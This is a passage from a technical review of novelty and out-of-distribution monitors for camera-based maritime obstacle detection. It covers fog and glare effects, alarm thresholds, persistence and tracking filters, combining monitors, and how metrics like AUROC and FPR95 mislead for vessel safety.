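| Altered colours and blur, for tolerance | 72.8% | 81.1% | 48.6 |
| Pasted unknown objects, for novelty (PEBAL) | 14.4% | 47.6% | 45.6 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 1.0% | 18.7% | 54.1 |

Training for tolerance improved the labels slightly but made new objects harder to separate from the rest of the scene. Training for novelty did the opposite. The same trade-off could affect a ship's network trained on many foggy pictures, since it might learn to treat any faint patch as water.

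Gao and colleagues' method directly trains the network to tell a new object from a change in weather. It pastes the outline of an unfamiliar object into the label map of a street, and an image generator renders the whole scene in a chosen weather. Because the object and its surroundings are rendered together, the network is less likely to detect the object by mismatched light or sharp edges. During training, the network must score new objects higher than familiar ones by a set margin, in both clear and changed weather, and must give a familiar car about the same score in both versions of the scene.

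The method could work with label maps of water, but Gao and colleagues note that it depends on the generator, which struggles with some classes. A half-submerged container might be one of them. The large gap between ACDC-POC and MUAD is another reason for caution. A distant container also covers far less than even 1% of the picture.

In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that weather had a much smaller effect. On their generated street scenes, the UNO method flagged 6.0% of ordinary pixels in clear weather and 6.8% in bad weather. But they picked the test pictures by hand and favoured those with clear labels, which may have excluded scenes where weather nearly hid the object. The results of Lee and colleagues are therefore a better indication of how badly dense fog could affect detection.

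All these experiments used everyday photographs or road scenes, not marine ones.

### Two monitors instead of one

No single score is good at detecting both new objects and changed conditions, so a vessel can run two monitors. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* supports using one detector for new categories and another for changes such as nightfall, when the categories are familiar but performance drops. The condition monitor would report the visible distance and any parts of the picture that are blocked or washed out by glare. The novelty monitor would report individual objects or regions, each with a bearing and, where possible, a distance.

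| Image condition | Novelty score | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Familiar scene, though the detector may still have missed something |
| Good | High | New object at a known place |
| Poor | Low | Nothing new within the visible distance, and no information beyond it |
| Poor | High | Either a familiar object changed by the weather or a new object in it |

A low novelty score in fog may mean that the water ahead is empty or that the camera can't see what is there. If visibility is 400 metres, the lack of an alarm doesn't show whether there is a container at 600 metres. The same applies to water hidden by a drop on the lens.

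A high novelty score in fog is the hardest case. The monitor can compare the score with those of familiar objects in similar conditions:

$$z = \frac{E-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $E$ is the object's energy, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the average and standard deviation of energy for familiar objects under condition $c$. Suppose familiar boats have an average energy of −8 in clear weather, with a standard deviation of 1, and −3 in fog, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A container with an energy of −3 in clear weather has a $z$ of 5 and stands out. If its energy rises to −2 in fog, its $z$ is only 2.

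If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of detections of familiar boats would also reach a $z$ of 2, enough to cause frequent false flags in busy waters. Adjusting for the fog removes most of these false flags, but it can't restore the separation between familiar and new objects lost to the fog. Filtering over time can help, since a real object keeps its place on the water.

Position in the picture also helps to tell weather from an object. On open water, points in the same row below a level horizon are at roughly the same distance, so uniform haze affects them about equally. If the scores rise along the whole row, the likely cause is weather. If one patch stands out from its neighbours, it is more likely to be an object, although a breaking wave can also stand out briefly. Other sensors may settle the question, but they have weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues note that S-band radar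 works well in bad weather but resolves small targets less well, and that thermal cameras work less well in heavy rain.

The condition monitor can also be wrong. If it mistakes fog for clear weather, the novelty monitor will flag every ferry. The opposite mistake could let a container pass undetected, because the threshold would be adjusted for fog. A large grey hull close to the camera might cause that mistake, because it fills much of the picture with a plain surface and lowers the contrast. Measuring visibility in several directions would make that mistake less likely.

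SeaShips-C offers an easy first test of the design. Engineers could train a detector on five of the six ship types, treat the sixth as new, and test the detector on clean and corrupted pictures. This would cover all four rows of the table, with the correct answers known, and show whether the novelty ranking reverses in poor conditions. The test would represent only one kind of new object, because a fishing boat resembles other ships much more than a container does.

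### Does cleaning up the picture help?

Haze removal can make a picture look far better without adding information about a faint object. If software knows $t$ and $A$, it can reverse the haze equation:

$$f = \frac{g-A(1-t)}{t}$$

At $t = 0.2$, the dark hull in the earlier example differs from the sea by 0.04, which is four times the camera's noise if that noise is 0.01. Dividing by 0.2 restores the difference to its original 0.2 but also raises the noise to 0.05, so the ratio is still four. At twice the distance in the same haze, $t$ is 0.04 and the difference is 0.008, smaller than the noise, so restoration produces a picture full of speckle.

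Restoration may still help a detector at moderate distances, because the detector learned from pictures with normal contrast. But mistakes in the restoration can hide objects or create false ones. Feng and colleagues describe a classic method, the dark channel prior, which assumes that most small areas of a clear picture contain some pixels that are very dark in at least one colour. That assumption often fails for bright sky and water, and the method then leaves artefacts. Wang and colleagues write that most restoration software targets one kind of damage, while real conditions cause several kinds at once.

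Learned restoration can also erase novel objects. The network generates what a clear picture would probably look like, based on its training examples. If those examples include many empty seas and no drifting containers, it may replace the faint grey smudge of a container with waves. The detector and the novelty monitor would then both miss the container, because the restored picture would show only ordinary sea.

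It is therefore sensible to run the detector on both the original and the restored picture, and to keep any obstacle found in either. The condition monitor should use only the original, because a restored picture may look clear when the view is not. Engineers could help measure the risk of erasure by adding small unfamiliar objects to Feng and colleagues' simulated scenes and counting how many a novelty monitor finds before and after restoration.

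## Turning scores into alarms

A monitor can produce thousands of scores an hour, far more than a vessel can act on. Engineers therefore set a threshold for raising an alarm, then usually add filters that check whether a high score persists and whether its source lies in the vessel's path.

### Setting a threshold from ordinary scenes

Real hazards are too rare to use for setting an alarm threshold, so engineers score ordinary scenes and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. The harbour monitor built by Christensen and colleagues, for example, uses the 95% quantile, which 5% of the ordinary scores exceed.

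The false-alarm rate will stay near 5% on a voyage only if the voyage's images resemble the calibration images, a condition that conformal prediction also requires. The calibration sample must also be large enough. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which studies a detector of deliberately manipulated images, repeatedly set a 5% threshold from 100 images. The actual false-alarm rate averaged 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At one frame a second, a rate of 3% means 108 false alarms an hour, and 7% means 252. Calibrating on consecutive, nearly identical video frames makes the actual rate vary even more.

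Calibrating on isolated pieces of data can also give the wrong rate. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested monitors for machine maintenance and found that thresholds met their target when calibrated on whole machine histories, but not when calibrated on separate windows of data. The equivalent for a ship is to calibrate on complete voyages.

A false-alarm rate can be correct overall but much higher for some kinds of traffic. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested a shore-based system that flags a boat if its speed or rate of approach is unusual for its class, as identified by a camera. The false-alarm rate was 4.9% over all harmless encounters but 12.3% for those with recreational craft. A threshold that works well in a shipping lane could therefore cause too many false alarms near a marina.

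### A new season, port or camera

Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, in *Seasons in Drift* (2021), measured how scores change over the year. They trained networks to rebuild February pictures from a thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. The simplest network's average error was 0.0042 for January pictures, 0.0109 for April and 0.0147 for August. With a threshold of three times the January average, the typical August picture would have set off an alarm. Adding one week of March pictures to the training data nearly halved another network's August error, from 0.0048 to 0.0025.

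One network, which predicted each frame from the four before it, had almost the same error all year. Nikolov and colleagues think this is because its design lets the background pass through almost unchanged. But a container already visible in the earlier frames might pass through just as easily, so a stable error doesn't prove that the network would be a useful monitor.

A new camera can have a similar effect. In *A Few Large Shifts*, mild changes in brightness and contrast left the false-alarm rate near 5%, but strong noise and coarse pixels raised it. Resetting the thresholds using ordinary images with the same defects brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. Engineers can therefore often correct the rate after a camera change by collecting ordinary images from the new camera and resetting the thresholds, without retraining the monitor. They need to do the same for a new port.

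Letting the monitor adjust its own threshold under way would be convenient but risky. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) reports that fixed thresholds set for 10% false alarms on training data produced 19.4% on new data. Balachandran also proves that, without labels, harmless drift and real novelty can be impossible to tell apart. If a tenth of the frames suddenly score high, the cause may be evening light or debris from a container spill. Raising the threshold to restore the usual alarm rate would be right for evening light but would hide the debris.

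Balachandran's own correction kept false alarms below 10% in all the drifted tests, but typically found only about two-thirds as many novelties as an ideal threshold. Detectors that stored their own flagged inputs as examples of novelty did much worse. When real novelties were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "novelties" were ordinary. Novelties at sea are likely to be rare and come in bursts too, so it is safer for engineers to check the images before changing a threshold.

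### Why 4% is too many

The harbour monitor flagged about 4% of ordinary test images. At one frame a second, that rate gives

$$3600 \times 0.04 = 144$$

alarms an hour. The estimate is also rough, because the test used only 100 ordinary images. A true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10% would be consistent with the result.

A simple remedy is to require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, the chance of three successive false flags would be $0.04^3$, or 0.000064. That would give 0.23 false alarms an hour, or about one every four hours.

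But a patch of glint that triggers the monitor in one frame is likely to trigger it in the next. If each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 144 flags come in about 29 runs averaging five frames each. Since 64% of runs ($0.8^2$) last at least three frames, the vessel still gets about 18 false alarms an hour. This is about 80 times the figure for independent frames, although the false-flag rate per frame is the same.

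Glitter can cause nearly all of a model's false detections. In a test under extreme conditions, the early segmentation model by Kristan and colleagues averaged 0.134 false detections per image with those caused by glitter included and 0.000 with them excluded.

### Persistence and tracking

Requiring three flags in a row is strict for an object that waves keep hiding. Radar systems often allow a few misses. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses a common rule that confirms a target after three detections in four scans. The three detections can be consecutive or have one miss between the first and last.

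The looser rule raises an alarm sooner for a container that the monitor flags in only half the frames. If the flags are independent from frame to frame, getting three in a row takes 14 frames on average, while getting three out of four takes about nine. The looser rule also raises more false alarms, about one every hour and a half if false flags are independent and occur in 4% of frames.

How much time a given number of frames covers depends on the frame rate. At ten frames a second, three frames cover only a fraction of a second, and a glint can easily last that long. Very short sequences still help when the network can use changes in the water's texture. In WaSR-T, the segmentation network by Žust and Kristan, adding a single earlier frame cut false detections by 30%.

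Persistence is more useful if the software also checks that successive flags come from the same place. A tracker predicts where an object should appear next and accepts a new detection only if it is close enough to the prediction. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how a tracker can "coast" through missed frames by carrying the prediction forward and widening the search area. The tracker deletes the track if no detection follows within a set time.

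That time has to suit conditions at sea. The road-traffic tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms an object after half a second and five matching detections, then drops it after half a second without a match. A swell could hide a container for longer than that. Keeping the track for five seconds would do little harm, because a container drifting at one knot moves only 2.6 metres in that time.

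*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (Ahmed and Frémont, 2026) tracks five floating containers with three drones and a surface vessel in simulation. Its tracker discards tracks that time out or become too uncertain, which should remove brief detections from reflections and wakes. But the detector made almost no errors in the simulation, so the results give little evidence of how well the tracker would filter out real sun glitter.

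Tracking can also help tell sun glitter from a floating object. Glitter stays at a constant bearing as the ship moves forward, while the bearing of a float off to one side changes. An object on a collision course also keeps a constant bearing, so the remaining clue is that its waterline moves down the picture as it approaches. With a camera 20 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, ten seconds at 15 knots moves the waterline by 23 pixels for a container that starts 300 metres away, but by less than two pixels for one that starts a kilometre away. Glitter directly ahead therefore remains hard to rule out at long range.

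Tracking objects across frames works better than setting a stricter threshold in each frame. In a coastal radar test, *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) found that a low threshold produced many false tracks and a high one missed vessels. The paper's method, which adds up weak signals along possible paths before deciding whether an object is there, found the vessels with few false tracks. The same approach could help cameras detect a faint container, although waves also move in consistent ways and could be mistaken for objects.

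### Slow changes

Gathering fog may never produce one extreme score. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current score, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$, and the sum then restarts from zero. Without the floor at zero, a long run of low scores would build up a large negative total, which the high scores caused by the fog would first have to cancel.

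If $k$ is 0.5 and fog raises the average score by one standard deviation, the test takes about 10 readings to raise an alarm with $h = 5$ and about 20 with $h = 10$. If ordinary readings are independent and follow a bell curve, raising $h$ from 5 to 10 also lengthens the average time between false alarms from about 940 readings to about 141,000. At one reading a second, that is an increase from 16 minutes to 39 hours. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) gives the general result that the time between false alarms can grow exponentially with the detection delay.

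Glint also distorts this calculation. A glint that scores 4 adds 3.5 to the sum in each frame, so three frames are enough to exceed even the higher limit. Engineers can cap each reading or average over longer periods. But if each reading is a one-minute average, 20 readings take 20 minutes, which is acceptable for nightfall but far too long for a fog bank.

How quickly the test detects a change also depends on what engineers assume about that change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports that, in traffic prediction experiments, the average delay was 16.4 time steps for a CUSUM given the right size of change and 25.8 for one given the wrong distribution. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports shorter delays, with no increase in false alarms, when each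 mode of driving had its own threshold. For a ship, the modes could be harbour and open sea.

Some other sequential tests become slower after a long normal period. In one experiment in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), the change came after 4,000 normal readings. The paper's method detected 90% of changes within 72 readings, while an older test needed 245. Most of a voyage is uneventful, so an evaluation that starts with fog already present would make the older test look faster than it would be at sea.

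### Ignoring water the ship won't reach

An obstacle far off to one side may need no alarm. A ship 30 metres wide might raise alarms only for obstacles in a corridor that extends 50 metres beyond each side of its hull. At one kilometre, this corridor spans about 7 degrees of a camera's 60-degree view. If false flags were spread evenly across the view, ignoring those outside the corridor would remove almost nine in ten at that distance.

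The corridor must widen with distance because obstacles move. A ship at 15 knots takes about 130 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a container drifting sideways at one knot moves 67 metres in that time. The container could start outside the 50-metre margin and still end up in front of the ship. The corridor must also include any water the ship might turn into. It can't filter alarms from monitors that score only the whole image.

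Filtering by appearance adds no waiting time but can remove real obstacles. A filter for water reflections in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) cut false detections by about 35% and correct ones by 1.65%. This is worthwhile if the lost detections are single frames of boats that the system still finds in other frames, but not if they are all of the same swimmer.

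### Combining monitors

The table shows how different rules would perform if each monitor raised a false alarm on 4% of ordinary frames, missed 30% of frames with a hazard, and made errors independently of the others.

| Rule for an alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 4% | 30% |
| Either of two | 7.8% | 9% |
| Both of two | 0.16% | 51% |
| At least two of four | 0.9% | 8.4% |

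If the monitors always made the same errors, every row would show 4% and 30%. Real monitors share only some errors, so their rates fall between these figures and those in the table. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in industrial data, uses the two-of-four rule. Because some of its indicators tend to rise together, it also checks the combined false-alarm rate on normal data. At sea, the rule also misses any small container that only one of the four monitors can detect.

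Robot experiments show that the choice between alarming on either monitor and requiring both depends on the system. *ReAP* (2026) tested two monitors on 150 runs of each of two robot control models. With one model, alarming on either monitor caught 21 more failures than requiring both, but raised 15 more false alarms. With the other, it caught 13 more failures and raised only two more false alarms.

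If an alarm sounds whenever any one monitor crosses its threshold, adding monitors makes false alarms more frequent. In a synthetic check, *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) set thresholds for 12 independent signals so that none raised a false alarm on two calibration series. On new normal data, at least one signal raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time. A cautious remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the monitors, so that four monitors with a total allowance of 4% get 1% each. Calibrating the combined alarm directly is less conservative, but requires normal data from all the monitors at once.

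A weighted score can catch a hazard that raises several monitors' scores only slightly. Suppose two monitors each read 1.5 standard deviations above normal. If their ordinary variations are independent, their average is 2.1 of its own standard deviations above normal, which is fairly unusual. If they always vary together, it is only 1.5. One way of combining confidences therefore needs either joint data from the monitors or strong assumptions about their independence (*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, 2021). Averaging can also hide a clear warning, since a novelty score of 5 and zeros from three other monitors average only 1.25.

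When two monitors look for different problems, such as fog and unknown objects, it seems better to raise an alarm if either one detects a problem, because there is no reason to expect both to detect it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) used this rule for a robot with a fast monitor and a slow one. The rule lets each monitor run at its own speed and makes clear which one caused the alarm. Together, the monitors caught 96% of failures with 14% false alarms.

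Requiring agreement makes more sense when two sensors examine the same patch of water. In scenes with sun glitter, *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018) raised its F-score by about 77% by checking each obstacle with a pair of cameras. But this check has a limited range. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 50 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two pictures, and one a kilometre away shifts by only half a pixel. Beyond the range where both sensors work, requiring both to agree would suppress real alarms. Ferreira and colleagues consider the best combination of monitors an open question.

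### Delay in seconds and metres

The next table gives average delays, at one frame a second, from the first frame in which the object or change appears. The slower speed is the normal speed of the harbour test vessel that Christensen and colleagues used.

| Filter | Delay | Distance at 15 knots | Distance at 2 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags in a row, object flagged in every frame | 2 s | 15 m | 2 m |
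| Three flags out of four, object flagged in half the frames | 8 s | 60 m | 8 m |
| Three flags in a row, object flagged in half the frames | 13 s | 100 m | 13 m |
| CUSUM with limit 5, average score up by one standard deviation | 9 s | 72 m | 10 m |
| CUSUM with limit 10, same change | 19 s | 149 m | 20 m |

The corridor filter adds no delay. An alarm that needs only one of two monitors to trigger goes off when the faster one does, while an alarm that needs both goes off when the slower one does.

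Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how far away the object is when it first appears in the picture. A ship travelling at 15 knots reaches a container that first appears at 220 metres in 28 seconds. If waves hide the container in half the frames, a rule requiring three flags in a row takes 13 of those seconds on average to raise an alarm, and the looser rule takes eight.

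## Measuring false alarms and missed novelties

A new threshold, filter or anomaly score helps a vessel only if it reduces false alarms or missed novelties at sea. Most studies measure these only indirectly, using AUROC, precision-recall area or FPR95, which describe how well a monitor's scores separate familiar test images from unfamiliar ones.

### Three standard scores

Suppose a monitor gives four novel objects the anomaly scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five familiar boats the scores 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. As the alarm threshold falls, the monitor flags more of both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of novel objects flagged against the share of familiar ones flagged. The area under this curve, called AUROC, equals the chance that a novel object scores higher than a familiar one, with ties counting as half. The novel object scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible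 pairs, so AUROC is 0.80.

The precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged objects that are novel (precision) against the share of novel objects that are flagged (recall). A common estimate of the area under it, AUPR, averages the precision measured each time lowering the threshold flags another novel object. In the example, those precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their average is 0.83. If the test had 500 familiar boats, with 100 at each of the five scores, the last two precisions would fall to 3/103 and 4/304 and the average would fall to 0.51, but AUROC would still be 0.80. AUPR therefore depends on how rare novel objects are in the test, and they are far rarer at sea than in any published test set.

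FPR95 is the false-positive rate when the monitor correctly identifies 95% of the positives, so its meaning depends on which class is positive. A test set might contain 100 familiar boats and 20 novel objects. If the boats are the positives, the threshold must let 95 of them pass. If six novel objects also pass, FPR95 is 30%, which is the rate of missed novelties. If the novel objects are the positives, the threshold must drop until the monitor flags 19 of the 20. If it then also flags 40 boats, FPR95 is 40%, which is the rate of false alarms.

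Becktor and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether familiar inputs or outliers count as positives, and that they cite one another's figures without stating which definition applies. The original papers on the energy score and logit normalisation treat familiar inputs as the positives, while the paper that introduced training on real outliers uses the outliers. Other papers report the true-negative rate instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

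Mixing the definitions of FPR95 can reverse a comparison. On the SHIPS pictures, VOS alone accepted 32.3% of outliers as known when it accepted 95% of known objects. VOS with dropout flagged 39.4% of known objects when it caught 95% of outliers. A reader who found these two figures in separate papers, both labelled FPR95, would choose VOS alone, even though adding dropout lowered the error rate under both definitions.

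The definition also changes how large an improvement looks. On the small CIFAR10 pictures, VOS cut the first kind of FPR95 from 51.7% to 24.0%, but the second only from 30.8% to 27.7%. AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. On SHIPS, VOS lowered it from 96.3% to 95.3% with known objects as positives, but raised it from 54.8% to 74.8% with outliers as positives.

### Objects that never enter the score

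For an object detector, AUROC and FPR95 usually cover only the boxes the detector draws. If it draws boxes around 10 of 100 containers and the monitor ranks all 10 above every familiar boat, AUROC is a perfect 1.0, even though the detector missed the other 90 containers.

Montoya and colleagues found this problem in the standard benchmark for unknown objects. A detector trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the images in one test set, so earlier AUROC and FPR95 figures for that set came from about 40% of its images. When they instead counted how many labelled unknown objects were detected, monitors detected about 14% of those that resembled a known class. Of the least similar objects, monitors based on the detector's outputs detected about 3% and those based on its features about 9%. AUROC did not differ clearly between similar and dissimilar objects.

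*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) defends VOS by explaining that it was meant to ensure the objects a detector boxes and accepts as known really are known, not to find every unknown object. VOS still increased the number of boxes on unknown objects by 25% on one driving dataset. The defence is fair to the method, but it doesn't make AUROC a suitable measure for a vessel, which must also avoid containers the detector fails to box.

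Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that counting unknown objects also has a weakness, because every unknown object in the test images must be labelled. If the monitor correctly flags an unlabelled one, that counts as an error. They recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

A detection can count as correct and still give the wrong distance. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) argues that the usual test, which measures overlap between boxes (IoU), is poorly suited to the sea because collision avoidance depends on the bottom edge of the box. For example, a hull might be 20 pixels high and 1,000 metres from a camera that is 20 metres up and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the box ends five pixels above the waterline but is otherwise exact, its IoU is 0.75, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. A navigation system that estimates distance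 from the bottom edge would place the hull at 1,333 metres.

### From frames to encounters

Per-frame scores give long encounters too much weight. If nine buoys each stay in view for 1,000 frames and one swimmer for 50, a monitor that flags every buoy frame and no swimmer frame catches 99.4% of the frames but misses the swimmer. Another monitor that flags one frame in ten of every encounter catches only 10% of the frames, but it could warn the vessel about all ten objects.

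Three other measures are closer to what a vessel needs:

- False alarms per hour: the number of separate false alarms divided by the hours of operation. A run of flags with one cause counts once, so the test has to state how long a gap starts a new alarm.
- Missed encounters: the share of encounters with a relevant novel object or scene in which no alarm comes in time.
- Distance or time to collision at first alarm: the distance when the alarm first sounds, or that distance divided by the closing speed.

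Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ on all three. In this constructed example, both monitors process one frame a second, watching an hour of ordinary sea and then ten containers. Each container is in view for the last 100 seconds before a ship at 15 knots would hit it. Both monitors flag 144 of the 3,600 ordinary frames and 800 of the 1,000 container frames. If every flagged frame gets the same high score and every other frame gets the same low score, both monitors have an AUROC of 0.88.

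Monitor A's false flags come in six unbroken runs, perhaps caused by patches of glitter. It also misses the first 20 frames of each encounter. Monitor B's false flags are single frames spread over the hour. Monitor B flags eight containers in every frame and the other two in none.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC per frame | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| False alarms per hour | 6 | 144 |
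| False alarms per hour if an alarm needs three flags in a row | 6 | 0 |
| Containers never flagged | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Distance at first flag | 620 m | 770 m for eight, none for two |

A simple persistence filter removes all of Monitor B's false alarms, which make the monitor look unusable when it is tested without one. Tests therefore have to include the filters that the vessel will use. However, no filter can recover the two containers that Monitor B never flags.

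The average warning distance would hide those misses. If a missed container counts as a warning at zero metres, both monitors average about 620 metres. It is more useful to choose the warning distance the ship needs and count the encounters with no alarm by that distance. With no persistence filter, if the ship needs 500 metres, Monitor A warns of all ten containers in time and Monitor B warns of eight. If it needs 700 metres, Monitor A is late every time and Monitor B still warns of eight. So the better monitor depends on the warning distance the ship needs as well as on the scores.

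### Should a monitor look for errors instead?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that unfamiliarity is the wrong target. They say a monitor should catch the model's mistakes, whether or not the input is new. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong.

They argue in part that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When they brightened test pictures in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The pictures look different after the first step, but the classifier is still right four times in five. A monitor that rejected all of those pictures would discard mostly correct answers, and it would still miss the classifier's mistakes on pictures that look ordinary.

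To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar one. They tested it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when all the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on familiar classes. It missed a larger share when the images showed familiar classes under changed conditions. The ranking of six real monitors also changed when they were scored on detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs.

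The 7% figure comes from tests in which new classes are common, and the share would probably be much higher at sea. For example, if a detector mislabels 3% of familiar objects and one object in a thousand is novel, even a perfect novelty monitor would catch only about one labelling error in 31.

One good reply, from Guérin and colleagues, is that a classifier has no correct label for a novel object, so every novel object is also an error. The two aims therefore agree on containers but differ on fog, glare and ordinary mistakes. Labelling errors also vary in importance. Most of the 30 mistakes on familiar objects might be leisure craft labelled as commercial vessels, which a ship would avoid anyway, while the one novel object could be a container that the detector has overlooked.

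Later work treats the approaches as complementary. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin (2026), propose three monitors for a system that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft is within its Operational Design Domain, one checks whether the image looks unfamiliar, and one looks for signs that the detector has made a mistake. They count the detector's output for an image as wrong if it misses a runway or draws a false box.

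A monitor can be judged by its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 70 of those and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The safety gain is the 70 rejected errors, the residual hazard is the 30 remaining errors, and the availability cost is the 45 rejected correct answers. A marine test could use the same measures but count encounters instead of images.

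Whether a monitor is judged on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on predicting errors affects which method performs best. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting errors. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes a stricter test in which a monitor must accept correct answers under appearance shift and reject all errors, including those on novel objects.

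The definitions of terms also need checking here. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as out of model scope if the network's internal features lack the content that its answer normally relies on. Under this definition, the monitor should reject the answer even if it is right by luck.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that two common scores, confidence and feature distance, don't reliably measure novelty. In one of their tests, a network had learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. The Mahalanobis distance identified dogs as new with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's task didn't require the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Likewise, a detector trained on boats and buoys may not learn what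 distinguishes a container from a boat.

For a vessel, it makes sense to count every relevant obstacle that the system misses or misplaces, and to report the novel ones separately. A single error rate would barely change if the system failed on a handful of containers among thousands of familiar boats.

### Faults in the test images

Some published error rates are wrong because test images meant to show only unknown objects contain known ones. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found known classes in 104 of the 1,852 images that many studies, including the earlier tests of VOS and activation boxes, use as examples of unknown objects. When a detector correctly finds a car in such an image and the monitor correctly accepts it, the test counts this as a missed unknown.

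Known objects made up about 13% of all detections in that set. They raised the measured FPR95, here the share of unknown objects accepted, by 9.9 percentage points for a detector of everyday objects and 5.6 points for one trained on driving scenes. These figures are estimates because Wu and colleagues used another trained detector to find the known objects, but the monitors were clearly better than their published scores.

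The familiar images have the opposite fault, because about 17% of the driving test images and 9% of the everyday ones contained an object from an unknown class, such as a camel or a penguin. If the detector labels the camel as a horse and the monitor flags it, this correct warning counts as a false alarm. Engineers who set the threshold to accept 95% of these "familiar" detections will therefore make it too lenient.

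Unusual members of known classes also loosen the threshold. When Wu and colleagues removed them from the everyday images, the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour monitor fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. They recommend reporting results with and without such objects. For a ship, the figure that includes them matters more, because ships do meet oddly shaped boats, and any alarms those boats cause are false alarms.

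Outlier sets for image classification can also contain known classes. *In or Out?* (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several popular outlier sets, and more than half of those from two sets, Places and Species, showed known classes. A version of Places was also one of the six outlier sets in the SHIPS test. If it included harbour scenes with boats, the test would have counted them as outliers, but nobody seems to have checked how many there were.

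Researchers usually respond by cleaning the data. Montoya and colleagues inspected their images by hand, and Wu and colleagues built two new sets of 1,000 images each, using software to discard any image with a known class. Cleaning helps, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that outliers from another source may also differ from the familiar images in appearance, so a monitor can score well by detecting the style of the picture. The paper instead looks for outliers inside the familiar set, starting from a recent relabelling that found that 2,597 of 50,000 standard test images belong to none of the thousand known classes.

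A test on clean images can still mislead if it rewards the wrong behaviour. Wu and colleagues also retrained detectors to treat objects that resemble known classes as background. Together with a novelty filter, this cut accepted detections on their unknown-object images from 1,367 to 127, and they count each removal as a success. That is reasonable if the only danger is labelling an unknown object as, say, a car. On a vessel, the same training could make the detector miss a floating container, and this would improve its score.

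### How many encounters are enough?

Even with perfect labels, a small test proves little. If a monitor detects each object independently with probability $p$, it has a chance of $p^n$ of detecting all $n$ objects. To find the lowest detection rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The monitor in the NTNU test scored ten out of ten, which gives a limit of $p = 0.74$. A monitor that misses one object in four would still have a 5.6% chance of a perfect score. The limit also assumes that the ten scenes are a fair sample of what the vessel will meet, which is rarely true of staged scenes.

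The same formula gives the number of encounters needed to show that the miss rate is below a given limit:

| Miss rate to stay below | Encounters needed with no misses | Encounters needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. Engineers should plan for more encounters and decide beforehand how many misses they will allow. Showing that a monitor meets a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 encounters without a miss.

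If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate and none occurs in $T$ hours, the true rate is below about $3/T$ per hour at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one false alarm a day therefore takes about 72 hours without any. Three false alarms in 100 hours would be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a true rate as high as one every 13 hours.

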